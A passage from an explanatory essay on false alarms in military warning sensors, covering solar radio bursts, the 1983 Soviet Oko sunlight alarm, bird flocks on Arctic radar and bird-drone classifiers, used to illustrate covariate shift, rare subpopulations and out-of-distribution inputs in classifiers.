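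In practice N is unknown, and the processor has to estimate it, commonly by averaging the power in neighbouring range cells. If it averages n cells and sets the threshold at a times their mean, the false-alarm probability is (1 + a/n)^(−n). With 16 cells, a probability of one in a million requires a = 21.9, compared with 13.8 when N is known. The threshold is 59% higher because an average of 16 readings is an uncertain estimate of N.

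The method also assumes that the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test, which is a fair assumption for solar noise, because it is the same at every range, but a poor one at the edge of an aurora. Suppose auroral clutter fluctuates like the noise but has ten times its power, and a cell just inside the clutter's edge has eight neighbours in the clutter and eight outside. The quieter neighbours lower the estimate, and the false-alarm probability in that cell rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800. A target surrounded by clutter can be missed because the clutter raises the threshold.

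### Which kind of shift a noisier background is

As with the moon echo, whether doubled noise counts as covariate shift depends on what the classifier receives. Suppose the input x is the power in one range cell, the answer y is "echo" or "no echo", and one cell in 10,000 contains an echo of the kind in the table. At normal noise, a reading of exactly 13.8N is about 8,600 times as likely from a cell with an echo as from an empty one, so the probability of an echo is 46%. At doubled noise, the same reading is only 17 times as likely, and the probability falls to 0.17%. Because p(y|x) has changed, this is concept shift rather than covariate shift.

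Now suppose the classifier's input is two numbers, the power in the cell and a measurement of the noise. A power of 13.8 units with noise of 1 is a different input from the same power with noise of 2. The right probability for each stays fixed as long as the measurement is accurate and the noise keeps the same type of distribution. Under those conditions, a solar burst only makes inputs with higher noise more common, so it produces covariate shift. At the edge of an aurora, the noise measurement is wrong, and the classifier is partly back to the situation where power was its only input.

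The calculation also applies to a detector that learns from examples. If it were given only the power in each cell and trained at normal noise to make as few errors as possible, it would learn to report an echo above about 14N, nearly the same rule as the engineers'. In a million cells it would find 87 of the 100 echoes and give about one false alarm, so 99% of its reports would be correct. After the noise doubled, it would still find 87 echoes but give about 930 false alarms, so only 9% of its reports would be correct. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 99.999% to 99.9%, because nearly all the cells are empty.

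More varied training data would help this detector only up to a point. If half its examples came from normal noise and half from doubled noise, its best single threshold would be about 25N. That would control the false alarms, but detection at normal noise would drop from 87% to 78%. A detector that also received the noise level could use 14N at normal noise and 27N at doubled noise. A real network that takes in many cells could estimate the noise level from them, much as CFAR processing does, if its training examples varied enough in noise level for doing so to reduce its errors.

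### The burst that people read as jamming

A jammer is a transmitter that hides targets by raising the noise in a radar's receiver. A solar burst also raises this noise, which is why people mistook one for jamming in May 1967.

According to Knipp and colleagues, the sun was low in the sky and visible from all three BMEWS sites when it produced the burst, and Thule's radar was especially well aligned with it. Military commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war, and crews prepared bombers for take-off. Solar forecasters from the US Air Force's weather service, who worked inside NORAD's headquarters, used observatory reports to persuade senior officers that the sun was the likely cause. The bombers stayed on the ground. They might have been hard to recall once airborne, because the storm was also disrupting radio communication.

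The physical evidence for the burst is strong, but the evidence that people took it for jamming is weaker and rests partly on the memories of some of the paper's co-authors, who were present or took part in the later analysis. The paper quotes a 1995 presentation, which says only that outside agencies "made uninformed decisions" about the disturbance. A participant interviewed by National Geographic recalled that his team recognised a natural cause after about ten minutes. The magazine attributes the interference to charged particles, but these began to disrupt polar radio only at 23:30 universal time, hours after the radio burst had arrived at the speed of light.

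Knipp and colleagues mention no missile warning from the BMEWS computers that day. The receivers were picking up strong noise from outside, so an indication of heavy interference would have been correct. People went wrong in the next step, deciding where the noise came from. The receivers could have provided some clues, such as whether the noise was strongest towards the sun, but the forecasters had better evidence in the reports from solar observatories.

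Radar operators had already mistaken the sun for enemy jamming during the Second World War, and a scientific paper described the episode in 1946. The Air Force's weather service had set up its solar observing network partly because solar and auroral interference affected some of NORAD's radars. Although the burst was of record size, the right explanation was already available to some people in the building.

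A later case is closer to an equipment error. On 15 July 2002, shortly after a strong solar flare with several radio bursts, a site in NORAD's radar network confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds". Knipp and colleagues, who quote this from the Air Force weather service's history, interpret it as a false detection of incoming targets caused by radio interference. The history entry doesn't name the radar or describe its threshold, so it is unclear whether the tracks came from random noise peaks or from something else in the processing. It records that forecasters had issued a warning based on the flare, so the people assessing the radar's report had a measurement of the background that didn't come from the radar.

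## Sunlight glint as a rare combination of ordinary conditions

The sun can disturb warning sensors with light as well as radio noise. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, attributes warnings of heavy interference from Soviet radars in April 1980 and December 1982 to solar noise. It attributes the better-known alarm of 26 September 1983 to sunlight. That day, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because starting a war with five missiles made little sense. Nearly all accounts of the cause involve sunlight, but they differ on how it triggered the alarm, and there is little direct evidence.

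### A view along the edge of the Earth

The satellites belonged to the Oko system, named after the Russian word for "eye". *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each carried an infrared telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across, and smaller telescopes that probably gave operators a wide view of the Earth. Each satellite sent its images to a ground station south-west of Moscow, where a computer determined whether they showed a launch. The sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space, but not against the Earth's surface.

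For this reason the satellites watched the American missile fields at a slant, from far to the east. Suppose that the satellite stands at an angle e above the horizon as seen from the missile. The satellite's line of sight continues past the missile, and it clears the Earth once the missile has climbed to a height of

h = R(1/cos e − 1),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. If e is 4 degrees, the missile appears against space from a height of 16 km. At 12 degrees, which Podvig gives as the approximate limit, it has to reach 142 km. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the height at five or ten miles, which corresponds to an angle of about three or four degrees.

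The satellites got this view by flying in long, narrow orbits that rose from about 600 km to 39,700 km. One orbit took about 718 minutes, and the satellite spent most of that time near the top, where it moved slowly. Each satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites, and the full design had nine.

Podvig gives several reasons for this arrangement, including a lack of sensors that could look straight down and the need to keep the satellites within sight of Soviet ground stations. Forden stresses another advantage. Light from clouds and snow near the edge of the Earth crosses a lot of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs some of it.

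If the whole atmosphere absorbs half of the infrared light that rises straight up through it, only about 4% of the light from a low cloud gets through at an angle of 12 degrees, because the path through the air is 4.8 times as long. A cloud 10 km up has only about a quarter of the air above it, so about 42% of its light gets through if absorption depends on the amount of air. The slanting view therefore gave good protection against low clouds and snow, but much less against high clouds.

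### The case for a mirror in the clouds

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the best-known explanation. It identifies the satellite on watch as Cosmos 1382 and says that a line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base, the centre of a missile field in Montana, would have reached the sun if extended at the moment of the alarm. The paper argues that high clouds over Malmstrom then reflected sunlight towards the satellite like a mirror. More clouds began to reflect sunlight as the minutes passed, and the system reported one launch after another, five in all.

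A mirror-like reflection can be far brighter than an ordinary one because it concentrates the light. A normal cloud scatters sunlight in all directions. If it sent the same light into a cone five degrees across, a satellite inside the cone and 12 degrees above the horizon would receive about 2,500 times as much. Even if only 1% of the light went into the cone, the satellite would see a reflection about 25 times as bright as the scattered light.

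Forden and colleagues call their explanation a "guess", and they assume the high clouds without citing a weather observation. They also do not discuss a problem with the reported time of the alarm. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, which was then four hours ahead of universal time, it was early afternoon in Montana and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror reflects light upwards at the same angle at which it arrives, so it would have sent the sunlight well above the satellite, which was no more than 12 degrees above the horizon. The reflecting surfaces would have had to tilt at least 14 degrees towards the satellite for the light to hit it. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom would also have missed the sun by 40 degrees or more.

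The sun and the satellite may still have been in opposite compass directions from Malmstrom, with the clouds scattering sunlight forwards strongly enough to trigger the software rather than reflecting it like a flat mirror. A smaller inconsistency concerns the satellite's position. Forden and colleagues place Cosmos 1382 almost 32,000 km up and just reaching its highest point, but at that height a satellite in the orbit Podvig describes would be nearly three hours from its highest point.

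In *EKS*, an article on Russia's current warning satellites, Hendrickx instead attributes the 1983 alarm to light from the setting sun, which he writes could easily blind the Oko satellites. The time of day counts against this explanation too, because the sun was far from the line of sight to Montana. But stray light can enter a telescope from outside its field of view, and Hendrickx notes that the current satellites carry a shade to keep it out.

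The only evidence from a Soviet investigation is second-hand. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that a high-level commission found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. His source is a 1993 publication by Yuri Votintsev, whom PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) identifies as a retired commander of Soviet missile-defence units and the first person to disclose the incident. Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents in general as "virtually nonexistent". The reported finding is a good reason to believe that light and software were both involved, but it fits scattered light, a mirror-like reflection and stray light equally well.

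Petrov's own account and most later histories date the alarm to September 1983, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) mentions a semi-official Russian history that puts it in July, which the project suspects is an error. A July date would rule out any explanation that depends on the equinox. With a September date, the equinox explanation remains a plausible reconstruction, though not an established cause.

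### New software and a second direction of view

According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, the computer program was rewritten after the alarm to filter out such reflections better. Forden and colleagues also mention changes to both hardware and software. Neither source explains the new rule. Programmers could have calculated in advance when the sun would be in a position to cause such reflections, as the operators at Thule did for the moon, but it is not known whether they did.

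The other repair was a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. Cosmos 1546 reached its position over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west, in May 1984. Podvig notes that it was a first-generation satellite like the others and saw American launches at the same grazing angle. But from Montana, the new satellite was due east, while the older ones were to the north-east when they passed over northern Europe. A cloud that reflects sunlight strongly in one of these directions will usually not do so in the other.

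The new position was even better for Malmstrom. From there, a satellite at 24 degrees west is almost 7 degrees below the horizon. A missile would come into view at an altitude of about 44 km, but the curve of the Earth would hide clouds at 10 km. Missile fields farther east did not have this advantage. At Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the satellite is about 7 degrees above the horizon, so it could see high clouds there.

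Podvig's history suggests that the plan for the geostationary satellite was older than the false alarm, although Forden treats the satellite as a response to the alarm and the timing fits. The Soviet Union registered seven geostationary positions in 1981, including the one at 24 degrees west, and the original application gave 1982 as the start of operations there. A satellite in that position also provided backup when too few of the others were working, which was a frequent problem. The alarm probably did not give the designers the idea, but it may have hastened the launch or given them another reason for it.

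From 1991, the Soviet Union and then Russia launched second-generation satellites that could detect a missile against the Earth's surface, although Hendrickx cites reports that their sensors performed below expectations. He also describes Russian work between 2011 and 2014 on ultraviolet detectors. These detect a band of light that the ozone layer absorbs almost completely, so sunlight in that band does not reach the clouds and reflect back, but a missile above most of the ozone is still visible. In principle, these detectors would not record the glint at all, whereas a software filter has to separate it from a missile after the sensor has recorded the two as similar signals. There is no evidence that the detectors have flown on a warning satellite.

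### Rare or out-of-distribution

Oko's designers knew about sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits, and had allowed for some of the ways these could combine. Podvig writes that an important reason for having nine orbital planes was to let several satellites watch the same area, so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds were less likely to blind them all at once. The designers thus expected that sunlight could hide a launch, but they seem to have prepared less well for it to cause false alarms.

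The reflection is therefore closer to the strong aurora over North Dakota than to the moon echo at Thule. Like that aurora, it is best described as a *rare subpopulation*, a very small part of the distribution the classifier was built for. Out-of-distribution inputs for Oko's software would be images from another satellite's telescope or images of another planet.

Whether the reflection was a rare event within the distribution or an input from outside it depends on what the designers intended. If they specified software that would work in every season and at every sun angle, a reflection at the equinox was in the distribution, however seldom it occurred. If they wrote the software on the assumption that the slanting view would keep all bright reflections out of the sensor, the reflection was an input they had excluded. The specification for lighting conditions would show which description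 is right, and recordings from the test period would help by showing whether such a signal had reached the software before. For a learned classifier, an investigator would search the training set for similar cases and, if there were none, ask whether the method of collecting the data could have produced one.

Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general quoted by PIR Center, said that the officers on duty had no experience with the new system and could not have expected such an effect. He was describing the system's users, so his testimony does not settle whether its designers could have expected it.

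An Oko satellite completes two orbits in about 1,436 minutes, four minutes less than a day. It therefore returns to the same place over the Earth about four minutes earlier each day, and takes roughly a year to return there at the same time of day. This means that one satellite meets a particular combination of season, time of day and viewing angle about once a year. Oko formally entered service in December 1982, and Forden suggests that September 1983 may have been the first such alignment since then.

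But satellites had been in place for earlier alignments. In early 1981, operators moved the satellites to the track from which they could watch the missile fields. According to Podvig's list of launches, Cosmos 1223 worked from November 1980 to August 1982, and Cosmos 1382 was launched into the same orbital plane in June 1982. So at least one of them was in that plane at the September equinoxes of 1981 and 1982. The skies over the missile fields may have been clear both times, the software may have been different, or it may have produced false reports that the testers blamed on early problems with the system. Any of these would be consistent with a rare subpopulation. Only a change in the satellites or their surroundings after 1982 would make a real shift more likely.

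Whether the distribution shifted also depends on the period of comparison. Over a full year, reflections near the equinox make up the same small share of the inputs as in any other year. But their share was about zero for the first nine months after the system entered service, then rose sharply on one night. Someone who estimated the distribution from those nine months alone would attribute the alarm to a subpopulation shift, although several years of recordings would show that such reflections are a normal seasonal event.

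### How easily testing misses a rare alignment

Suppose that an alignment lasts two days a year and that engineers test the system on 100 days chosen at random. The chance that they miss it every time is

(1 − 2/365)^100,

or about 58%. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, they would need about 545 random days. If the engineers instead test on 100 consecutive days, starting on a random date, the chance of missing both days of the alignment rises to 72%, because neighbouring days share the same season.

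The combination also requires high clouds in the right place, which makes it rarer. If such clouds occur on only 30% of days, independently of the alignment, 100 random test days have about an 85% chance of missing the combination. A full year of tests could also miss it. If the two days of the alignment have independent weather, there is a 49% chance that neither has suitable clouds, and the chance is higher if the weather persists from one day to the next.

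These figures apply to engineers who choose test days without knowing about the alignment. An engineer who suspects it can calculate the dates from the orbit and test on those days, or add an artificial reflection to recorded images on any day. One well-chosen test may be more useful than hundreds of random ones. Similarly, developers of learned classifiers can collect or simulate examples of a rare condition once they have thought of it. Collecting more of the usual data is an inefficient substitute, because a condition that makes up one example in 10,000 will still make up about one in 10,000 after the data set doubles.

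### Sunlight in automated systems

The Geostationary Lightning Mapper, a camera on American weather satellites, has a similar task to Oko's but meets reflected sunlight much more often. It takes about 500 pictures a second in a narrow band of near-infrared light and reports sudden flashes. Most of these are lightning, but some are *bolides*, very bright meteors. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that NASA researchers trained to find the bolides among the reports. The classifier has to reject both lightning and glint, the mirror-like reflection of sunlight from water or cloud.

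Motion helps distinguish glint from a bolide. The point on the Earth that reflects sunlight towards a geostationary satellite drifts a few hundred metres a second as the sun moves across the sky, while a meteor enters the atmosphere at 11 km a second or more. Each camera pixel covers about 8 km directly below the satellite, so a fast meteor can cross from one pixel to the next in a second, while the glint barely moves. A meteor falling steeply towards the point below the satellite shows less sideways motion, so it is harder to distinguish from glint this way.

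Glint is not a rare subpopulation for this camera. The camera sees a whole face of the Earth, and on a smooth globe one point always reflects sunlight towards the satellite, except when the Earth blocks the sun. That point crosses the camera's view every day, so a few weeks of data should contain many examples for a classifier to learn from. If the classifier still confuses glint with a bolide, that is more likely to be an ordinary error than a result of missing data.

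For several weeks around each equinox, the sun also shines past the edge of the Earth and into the camera near local midnight. A training set from June and July would include plenty of glint but none of this direct light. The gap would not be apparent from the number of examples, because the camera records enormous numbers of flashes in any two months, so someone would have to check the dates to find it.

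In cars, sunlight more often causes missed objects than false alarms. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the driver-assistance software that the company calls Full Self-Driving. The agency had received reports of four crashes in visibility reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which a car struck and killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation does not mean that the agency has found the software defective.

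This only partly resembles 1983, because Oko's software identified sunlight as a missile, while glare can hide something that is really in the road. A low sun is also common when driving west in the evening, so Tesla's training data very probably contains many examples of it. Any rare subpopulation would be a narrower combination, such as a low sun, a dusty windscreen and a person standing beside a stopped car. Such combinations are harder to dismiss in a large fleet. If each of the 2.4 million cars makes one trip a day with the software switched on, a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur more than twice a day on average.

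## Bird flocks and other lookalikes

Birds fly at the same low altitudes as aircraft that air-defence radars are meant to detect, and unlike the positions of the moon and the sun, theirs can't be looked up in an almanac. The best-documented case of the trouble they cause comes from Barter Island, off the north coast of Alaska, where the US Air Force had an unattended radar, the AN/FPS-124. It was part of the North Warning System, a chain of stations for detecting bombers and cruise missiles coming over the Arctic.

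The system's specification allowed 15 false reports per scan. *Test Report for AN/FPS-124 Field Testing of False Reports Study* (Mattisinko, 1992) gives an average of 41 during spring and summer, with peaks of 78. Birds and radio interference from neighbouring radar sites and oil rigs caused the false reports. They were tracks of supposed aircraft, not warnings of attack, and together they overloaded the regional operations centre that received them.

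### Fast aircraft made of slow birds

Some of the tracks had speeds of up to 600 knots (1,110 km/h), far faster than any flock flies. Mattisinko attributes these speeds to the way the computer joined detections.

For every track, the computer predicted where the object should be on the next scan and searched a small area around that point. A detection in that area updated the track, and a detection outside all such areas could start a new one. Over the Alaskan coast in summer, many of these unmatched detections came from bird flocks spread over a large area. The computer sometimes joined echoes from two different flocks, as if a single aircraft had flown between them. If a radar scans each part of the sky every 12 seconds, two flocks 3.7 km apart produce an apparent speed of 600 knots. The false tracks lasted only a few scans. A test report supports this explanation for Barter Island, but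 false pairing is only a conjecture for the 1960 moon alarm.

Suppose, for example, that 500 unrelated detections lie at random within 100 km of a radar, and that the computer joins any two that are less than 3.7 km apart on successive scans. Each detection then has 0.68 possible partners on average, so there are about 340 pairs. If the computer also requires a third detection within 1 km of the position extrapolated from the pair, about one pair in 20 will have one by chance, and 17 false tracks will start on every scan. The number of false tracks grows with the cube of the number of detections, so half as many detections would start only two.

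The computer's rule depended on detections close together in space and time coming from one object. This works well in an empty sky but badly among hundreds of flocks. The individual detections could all be correct, since real birds had returned the echoes, and the error arose only when the computer joined them. Current trackers still rely on closeness. In *Autonomous Radar Ornithology*, Jones (2026) evaluates a bird tracker for marine radar that uses a "global nearest neighbour" method, which generally means pairing detections with tracks to minimize the total distance between them.

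The false tracks could also cause the system to miss real aircraft. The computer could hold only 200 active tracks, and in spring and summer it was usually near that limit. That left little capacity to start a track on a newly arrived aircraft or to take the extra looks needed to follow one through a turn. Changing a detection threshold trades false alarms against misses, but here both could rise together because real and false tracks competed for the same computer.

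### The tests of August 1990

Unisys modified the software, and engineers tested it at Barter Island in August 1990. After one change, the radar could no longer start a track from detections in the zero-Doppler filter, which passes echoes from objects with almost no speed towards or away from the radar. Other changes tightened the rules for accepting a track and altered how the radar managed its load.

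The engineers also tried different speed thresholds. The radar reported a track only if its speed over the ground was above the threshold.

| Software | Speed threshold | Reports per scan | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 knots | 30 to 40 at peak times | strong wind behind the migrating birds |
| Modified | 90 knots | fewer than 1 | 8 bird tracks in six hours |
| Modified | 60 knots | 3 | the hours straight after the 90-knot test |
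| Modified | 40 knots | 1.8 on average, 8 at most | lighter wind |

The wind had dropped by the time the 40-knot threshold was used, which should otherwise have let through more birds than the 60-knot one. During the first test, the east wind reached 30 knots at ground level and pushed the speed of westbound flocks above 60 knots. In *Gervės ar dronai?*, a Lithuanian news report published by Diena.lt in October 2026, ornithologist Gediminas Petkus says large birds can fly at 40 to 70 km/h (22 to 38 knots), and sometimes faster depending on the wind. A 30-knot tailwind would raise those speeds to between 52 and 68 knots.

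Since the weather and the number of birds changed from test to test, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the software. A fairer comparison comes from 18 August, when the engineers ran both versions at 40 knots. The original software held about five times as many active tracks as the modified version, which averaged 18.

Mattisinko concludes that the changes cut false reports from an average of 30 per scan to less than one. This count leaves out migrating flocks, which he classes as "true reports" because they were real objects moving faster than the threshold. That is reasonable as a test of the tracker, which followed its rules, but staff at the operations centre would still have received a flock of birds as a possible aircraft. With the birds included, there were three reports per scan, still well under the limit of 15.

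The new rules also made weak targets easier to lose. A helicopter towed spheres of known radar size past the site. The radar reported the larger sphere continuously out to 58 miles with the original software, but only to 45 miles with the modified software, which then reported it intermittently out to 63. The modified software also lost the smaller sphere between 11 and 16.5 miles, because it dropped a track after three missed detections instead of eight. If a radar detects a weak target on half its scans, the chance that it misses the target on all of the next three scans is 12.5%, compared with 0.4% for the next eight.

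The engineers raised the number to five only after the sphere tests, so they never tested the final version with a sphere. The helicopter also towed the sphere straight towards or away from the radar. An aircraft flying across the beam would produce detections in the filter that could no longer start tracks, and the sphere runs did not test how long the radar would take to report such an aircraft. Mattisinko considered the sensitivity good enough for the specification but recommended a thorough analysis of the test data before the Air Force adopted the changes.

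### Which measurements make a flock look like an aircraft

A flock of birds moving at 65 knots is a near-OOD input to a classifier built only for aircraft, because it is not an aircraft but moves at the speed of a slow one. Whether an input is near or far depends on what the sensor measures. Geese are easy to tell from a light aircraft in a close photograph, but may not be on a radar that measures only position, speed and echo strength.

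The label is less certain for the AN/FPS-124 itself. It had a speed threshold and an allowance for false reports, so its designers evidently expected some slow clutter. They seem to have underestimated how much there would be in summer and how fast it would move in a strong wind. If so, the flocks differed from the expected clutter in speed and density, not in kind.

The processor lacks wind data here, just as a radar in a solar burst lacked the noise level. A flock with an airspeed of 35 knots and a 30-knot tailwind has a ground speed of 65 knots. So does a light aircraft flying at 95 knots into the same wind. Ground speed alone can't distinguish the two, but a processor with wind data for their height could subtract the wind and compare their airspeeds of 35 and 95 knots.

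The 600-knot tracks are a different problem because no object corresponded to them. A classifier given only the finished track would receive a speed and position that fit an ordinary fast aircraft. A check for unfamiliar inputs at that stage might find nothing odd, so it would need the separate detections, or at least a measure of how crowded the sky was.

### Older stories about geese and swans

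Barter Island was also the site of the first station on the Distant Early Warning Line, the chain of radars that the North Warning System replaced. In a popular Cold War story, geese triggered a Soviet bomber alarm on that line. The story usually comes without a date, station or log entry, so it is poor evidence for any particular alarm. Such an event is plausible, though, because birds were among the sources of false targets when engineers began connecting air-defence radars to computers in the 1950s.

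In the usual version of the swan story, NORAD received several alarming messages on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, including one about unidentified aircraft over Turkey that turned out to be swans. But NORAD did not begin operating until September 1957. A later writer may simply have used a familiar name for an older headquarters, but the error suggests that the details were retold several times. It is also unclear whether a radar made the mistake, since observers on the ground can report aircraft too, so the story is weak evidence about how a warning sensor classifies birds.

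Better evidence that birds have led to military responses comes from the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), the transcript of a press briefing on 12 February that year. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that over the years fighters had taken off to investigate radar tracks and failed to match them to anything. People attributed some of these tracks to birds, some to weather, and some to nothing. He gave no numbers, and an attribution made after a fighter has found nothing is partly a guess.

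### What a speed filter hides

Bombers and cruise missiles fly several times faster than birds, so a speed threshold works well when they are the only targets that matter, but it hides slower targets. At Barter Island, a threshold of 90 knots would have removed a light aircraft that flew at 110 knots into a 30-knot wind, because its ground speed was only 80 knots. It would also have removed any balloon drifting on that wind.

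VanHerck was speaking eight days after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD* (Martinez and Seyler, 2023) reports his admission that NORAD had missed earlier balloons at the time. This does not prove that speed filters hid them, but it shows why it is easy to underestimate how much a filter misses, because people investigate false alarms, while an object that a radar has discarded leaves them nothing to investigate.

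After the 2023 balloon, NORAD's staff reanalysed their radar data and changed the filters. VanHerck called these filters "velocity gates" and said they remove slow clutter, and that staff can also filter by altitude. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever doesn't resemble the threats they expect. Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian parliamentarians that the new settings let through slower objects with weaker echoes, but also risked more false contacts, possibly including birds and windblown dust (openparliament.ca).

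Fighters then shot down three more objects: one over Alaska on 10 February, one over the Yukon the next day and one over Lake Huron the day after (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that the radar changes might partly explain the increase in detections, and VanHerck added that people were looking harder. Anyone who received only the finished tracks saw a distribution shift, even if the sky contained no more objects than before.

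In the Lake Huron case, people faced the tracker's problem of deciding whether separate radar contacts came from the same object. Fighters searched for a radar contact over Montana and found nothing, and the operators lost the track around sunset. Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but said nobody had confirmed this. A wrong match would have combined two objects into one track, as the computer in Alaska had done with bird flocks.

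### Birds reported as drones in 2026

A speed filter is even less useful near Russia and Belarus, where slow drones have become a real danger. According to European Pravda's *Польша заподозрила нарушение воздушного пространства со стороны Беларуси, это оказались птицы* (2026), Poland's Operational Command announced on 6 September 2026 that an unidentified object had probably entered the country from Belarus. It sent a military helicopter to check and said that weather or an anomaly might have caused the signal. Antena 3's *Polonia a fost alertată de o ţintă aeriană suspectă venind dinspre Belarus* (2026) adds that Rzeszów airport suspended flights. The command later concluded that the signals had come from a large flock of birds.

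A week later, Lithuania closed Vilnius airport over a suspected drone, and a NATO fighter took off to investigate. Cyprus Mail's *Lithuania says drone sighting turns out to be flock of birds* (2026) reports that the airport reopened within 38 minutes, after the fighter identified a flock of birds by sight. Lithuania's crisis centre said that on initial radar readings, "marks left by birds and drones can be similar".

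The visual identification makes Vilnius the stronger case, though neither country released the radar data or described the software behind the first report. The radars may not have had a learned classifier. Authorities in both countries treated the first reading as something to check, which meant closing an airport and sending up aircraft.

The causes of Lithuania's later alarms are less clear. Diena.lt reported that fighters and a helicopter found nothing after another alert on a Saturday. The head of the crisis centre said the cause might have been an anomaly or a flock. Members of parliament said birds had also caused fighters to take off on the Sunday, but the army called that flight routine training. Attributing every unexplained track in the migration season to birds would overstate how well anyone understands these alarms.

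### Classifiers trained on birds and drones

Echo strength does little to distinguish small drones from birds. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which the two had similar radar cross-sections, a measure of how strongly a target reflects radar. Many learned classifiers therefore use *micro-Doppler*, the extra frequency shifts produced by moving parts such as propellers and wings.

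A part of a target that moves towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. The tip of a 12 cm propeller blade turning 100 times a second moves at 75 metres a second. At a wavelength of 23 cm, the blade spreads the drone's echo by up to about 650 hertz on either side of the shift from the drone's body. A wing that moves at 5 metres a second relative to a bird's body spreads the echo by only 43 hertz. The classifier usually receives a *spectrogram*, a picture of the echo's strength at each frequency over time, and learns to sort these pictures much as an image classifier sorts photographs.

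Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar*, used the signal from the rotors to detect drones outside the radar's line of sight. Their network was 86.11% accurate on five types of drone. That figure does not measure how often the network would mistake a bird for a drone.

Small propellers may return too little power to show up clearly, so White et al. (2023) tried to separate birds from drones by the width of the body's Doppler signal. This method classified 83% of examples correctly when each contained a single target. A neural network reached 89% on a larger set that also included examples with several targets and with birds and drones together. Because the two figures come from different sets of examples, the gap between them isn't a fair measure of how much the network improved accuracy.

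None of these percentages measures how much accuracy a classifier loses on another radar, but physics gives a reason to expect some loss. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the same propeller would spread the echo by about 5,000 hertz instead of 650. The same drone would therefore produce a different spectrogram, which is covariate shift. Engineers can remove this difference by converting frequency to speed before feeding the spectrogram to the network, but differences in noise, resolution and pulse rate would remain.

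A new site also changes the background. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Classification of Drones* tests a bird-drone classifier on weak signals to see how well it handles new drone models and new clutter, and stresses that the ratio of signal to background limits performance. The proportion of birds may change too. Suppose a classifier gets 97% of drones and 81% of birds right. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 81% at a site with 99 birds for every drone, even if it classified each kind of target as well as before. Reporting separate figures for birds and drones would avoid this confusion.

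The way researchers split their data can hide how much accuracy a classifier loses in a new place. If they cut one flight into many short spectrograms and split them at random, nearly identical spectrograms from the same drone on the same day will end up in both the training set and the test set. Testing on a site or radar left out of training would give a better estimate of performance in a new place.

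*Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) points out that the radars airports use to track birds do not identify species, although speed, height and migration routes differ a good deal between species. To test a network on a new species, someone has to label the radar data using photographs or observations. A network trained on gulls could do badly on cranes, and without species labels its overall score for "birds" would not show it.

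*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that systems that recognise drones by their radio transmissions are typically designed on the assumption that every type was present in training, but new and modified types keep appearing. Simulation could fill some of the gaps in training data if the simulated drones are realistic. In *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*, White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on simulated drone signals and tested it on real ones. The motor speeds chosen for the simulation significantly affected the classifier's accuracy.

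Lithuania is now adding a second kind of sensor, a Ukrainian system called SkyFortress that listens for low-flying drones. A propeller and a crane sound quite different, so listening avoids the radar's confusion, but acoustic classifiers face shifts of their own. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), recordings from a second microphone formed a separate cluster inside the network, and comparing recordings with their neighbours was enough to tell the microphones apart about 98% of the time. The paper still predicts little effect on performance in that setting. A measurable shift in the inputs can leave the classifier's answers unchanged if it doesn't affect the features that separate drones from noise.

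Drone makers can also choose those features deliberately. The Vanguard USA's *Ornadyne bird-like O1 drone fools sensors at Edwards* (2026) describes a one-pound drone that flies by flapping its wings. Its manufacturer says that other companies' sensors classified it as a bird during a US Air Force event in September 2026. The official release doesn't name the sensors, and no government evaluator has publicly confirmed the result. The claim is physically plausible, because an aircraft without propellers produces no propeller micro-Doppler and makes less noise. A classifier that had learned to label anything with flapping wings as a bird would discard the drone, and adding more real birds to the training set would only strengthen that rule.

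## Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that mistakes a drone for a bird does less harm if it reports low confidence, because someone then has a reason to check. Two of the false alarms described above are famous for their high confidence. According to popular accounts, the American warning system reported an attack in 1960 with 99.9% certainty, and the Soviet system gave its 1983 alarm the highest grade of reliability.

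### The 99.9% of 1960

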